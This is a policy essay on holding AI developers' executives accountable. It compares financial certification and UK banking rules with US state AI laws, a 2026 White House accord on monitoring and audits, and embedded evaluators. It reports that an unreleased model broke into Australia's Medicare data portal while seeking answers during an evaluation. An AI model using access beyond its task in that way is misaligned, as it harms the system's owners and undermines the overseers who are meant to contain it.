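A signature doesn't prevent blame-shifting either. Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive charged under the certification rule. Five of his former chief financial officers pleaded guilty to taking part in a huge accounting fraud. Scrushy said his subordinates had deceived him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. The words "as far as they know" protect honest executives from liability for other people's lies, but they also give dishonest executives a reason to avoid learning about fraud.

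### A named manager for each risk

Britain's Senior Managers Regime, which began for banks in March 2016, makes it harder for a manager to claim that something was somebody else's job. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can fine or ban the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

One of the first cases began in 2018, when the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system too soon and many of them lost access to their accounts. In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of Britain's two main financial regulators, fined the former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for relying on inadequate assurances that a supplier was ready. TSB paid £48.65 million, about 600 times as much. The case shows that a regulator can judge whether someone checked properly before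 a launch, though it took five years and the penalty fell on the head of technology.

A favourable review by the Prudential Regulation Authority in December 2020 found that a large majority of the firms it surveyed thought the regime had improved behaviour, but firms have an obvious reason to tell their regulator this. The review had no comparison group, because all banks joined the regime on the same day. An earlier review by the other regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, found that banks often could not explain what a breach of its conduct rules would look like in their own business. This is the box-ticking problem, in which staff can complete the training and sign the forms without learning what to avoid.

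The reviews therefore support the idea that managers pay attention when they are named as responsible. They don't establish how many accidents this prevents, and their evidence is less persuasive than the difference between bankers who married before and after the property laws.

### Three state laws and no named executive

California, New York and Illinois have passed safety laws for developers of the most advanced AI models. California's has applied since January 2026, and the other two take effect on 1 January 2027. All three rely mainly on publication and reporting. Developers must explain how they manage catastrophic risks, and the state's attorney general can seek fines if they break the rules.

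Illinois Senate Bill 315, signed in July 2026, has the strongest provisions for outside checks. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to hire an independent auditor every year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with its own safety framework, and can have no financial interest in the developer, according to a summary by the software reseller Carahsoft. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days (McDermott, *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*). Audits don't begin until January 2028.

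An audit of this kind checks whether a company kept promises that it wrote itself. If the law had applied to Anthropic in 2023, an auditor could have checked its promise to pause if it lacked adequate protections. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026, so an auditor can no longer hold the company to it. Fines for breaking a framework can also encourage companies to write weaker ones.

The fines are also small. Illinois can charge up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The smallest company that needs an audit has revenue of about $500 million a year, or $1.4 million a day, which is more than the maximum first fine. In the earlier example, where skipping a test earned a company $20 million, a $3 million fine would not deter it even if discovery were certain. The embarrassment of a public case might matter more.

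AI developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours in Illinois and New York, and within 15 days in California, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois requires them to alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

Employees often know about a problem long before an auditor could. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that large developers in Illinois will need an anonymous internal channel for complaints, monthly updates for the employee who complained, and quarterly summaries for officers and directors. Staff can also call a hotline run by the attorney general. California protects some employees who report catastrophic risks, but New York's law has no whistleblower provisions. The quarterly summaries could be useful because an executive who has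 received one can't easily claim, as Scrushy did, that nobody told him about a problem.

None of the three laws appears to make a named executive personally liable for a model's safety. Lawyers' summaries of the Illinois act describe penalties for developers but none for the people who run them. The act requires each large developer to explain its internal governance, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). This may lead a company to identify who makes its decisions, as Anthropic already does, but if that person broke the company's framework, the company would pay the penalty. According to Carahsoft, the act doesn't give the public a new right to sue.

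Sarbanes-Oxley already applies to publicly traded developers such as Meta and Alphabet, but it requires their executives to certify financial reports, not the safety of their models.

### The White House accord

Six executives signed a safety document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It is one page long, according to CNA's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives*. The chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it, as did Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and President Trump, according to Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*.

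They agreed that each company would have four layers of protection:

- Controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, including whether it breaks into other computer systems.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work and fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment.
- An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people.

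The executives who signed the accord promised what their companies would do in future, with no legal penalty for failing. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It makes each company responsible for its own technology but assigns no duty to the executive who signed. By contrast, executives who sign a company's accounts vouch for a particular document, and a prosecutor can try to prove that they knew it was false.

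The accord leaves much for the companies to decide. It creates no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Auditors are to assess whether a company's controls work "as intended", so a company whose controls are meant to do little could pass easily. The board committee may also have little power at Meta or SpaceX, where one man can replace the directors.

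Companies have begun to fill in some details, including deadlines that would make any delay visible. At a meeting on 3 December, they agreed to form the internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026, according to CNA. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and will aim to have their board committees meet by then.

Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a government "Super Intelligence Force". Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reports that its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Clayton ran the SEC from 2017 to 2020, so he knows how executive certification works, but under the current accord he has no signed safety statement to enforce.

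Critics doubt that companies can police themselves. Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* quotes Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who argues that only strong legal liability, regulation and a change in the race itself can reduce the risks. But the accord allows for its steps to become law later, and a company that has already hired an auditor might resist such a law less.

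### Evaluators with access badges

An embedded evaluator could see much more than an auditor who visits once a year. Anthropic has promised to admit evaluators and give them continuing access like that of its own employees, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators would have offices, badges and company laptops, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. They could therefore examine a model while the company was still deciding what to do with it.

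It is less clear what happens after an evaluator finds a problem. Neither company appears to have promised to let an evaluator block a release, and breaking the pledge carries no legal penalty. An evaluator who could warn a regulator or publish a finding without the company's approval would have more influence than one who could only write to the chief executive.

It is also difficult to keep outside checks independent. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told the newspaper that the checks will remain voluntary and under company control until companies make their commitments firm and public. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, objects more broadly to a few powerful companies in one country setting the standards. Evaluators who spend years among a company's staff may come to share its outlook, and those who hope for another contract have a reason to please it.

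### An apology in Sydney

OpenAI's appearance before an Australian parliamentary committee on 6 October 2026 shows what answering to outsiders after an incident can achieve. On 18 June, one of its unreleased models had broken into a data portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance system, while looking for answers during an evaluation. OpenAI learnt of this in August but did not tell the government until 10 September, 84 days after the breach, when it emailed a publicly listed address. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that Altman declined to attend and sent Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, who began with an apology.

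The politicians depended heavily on OpenAI for their information. Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might never have come to light if the company had not sent the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He said OpenAI had wanted to understand the facts before telling anyone. He also said that staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and so contacted technical people, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

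By the time of the hearing, OpenAI had changed some of its practices. It now monitors models in training in real time, with an alarm if they use the internet in unauthorised ways. This helped it tell the state of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours. Kwon said that the share of OpenAI's computing power devoted to alignment, the work of making models do what people intend, had risen substantially to a "low double-digit percentage". That would be a real increase in safety investment. But the hearing doesn't deserve much credit for these changes, because they came before it, and the attack on Hugging Face and the resulting publicity had already given the company reasons to make them.

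No one faced a personal penalty at the hearing. The government was still considering whether OpenAI had broken the law and whether to require companies to report such incidents. OpenAI said it would welcome such a requirement. The US state laws might not have forced an earlier warning. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly concerns death, injury and catastrophic risk, so a breach that exposed only non-sensitive statistics might not count. Under these laws, developers also report to state agencies, not necessarily to the organisation whose system a model has entered.

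### Before release and after

Hearings, fines and incident reports come after the release that caused the trouble, so they can't stop it. But executives who expect them can make different decisions beforehand, as the bankers with more to lose seem to have done. For that to happen, the expected penalty has to be large, likely and personal enough to compete with the reward for going first. The current state fines are too small, and Altman's absence from Sydney shows how easily a chief executive can avoid even the minor discomfort of appearing in person.

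Annual audits have a similar timing problem. If a company released a model every two months and the auditor arrived on the day of the sixth release, the year's models would have been in use for an average of five months. An audit can improve how a company makes its next decision, and executives may prepare for it, but it does not stop or delay the release of any particular model.

Two of the measures apply early enough to affect a model's release. Embedded evaluators could find a problem while engineers can still fix it. Illinois will require a transparency report, including a summary of the company's catastrophic risk assessment, before a company deploys a new or substantially changed model. The company risks a fine if the report is misleading. If a named executive had to sign the report and faced a personal penalty for a knowingly false statement, the rule would be close to Sarbanes-Oxley.

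A signature and an evaluator would reinforce each other. In the earlier example, a hired chief executive gained $200,000 by skipping a test that outsiders had a 10 per cent chance of noticing, so the personal penalty had to exceed $2 million to deter this. If an evaluator's presence raised that chance to 50 per cent, a penalty of just over $400,000 would be enough. The evaluator would also leave a record of what the executive had been told, making it harder for the executive to blame subordinates later.

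Such a rule could make an executive too cautious, because the person who signs bears the penalty while customers get most of the benefit from a useful model. Lawmakers could protect anyone who ran the required tests and disclosed the doubtful results. That would make executives less afraid to sign, but it would also bring back box-ticking unless evaluators could ask for tests not on the list.
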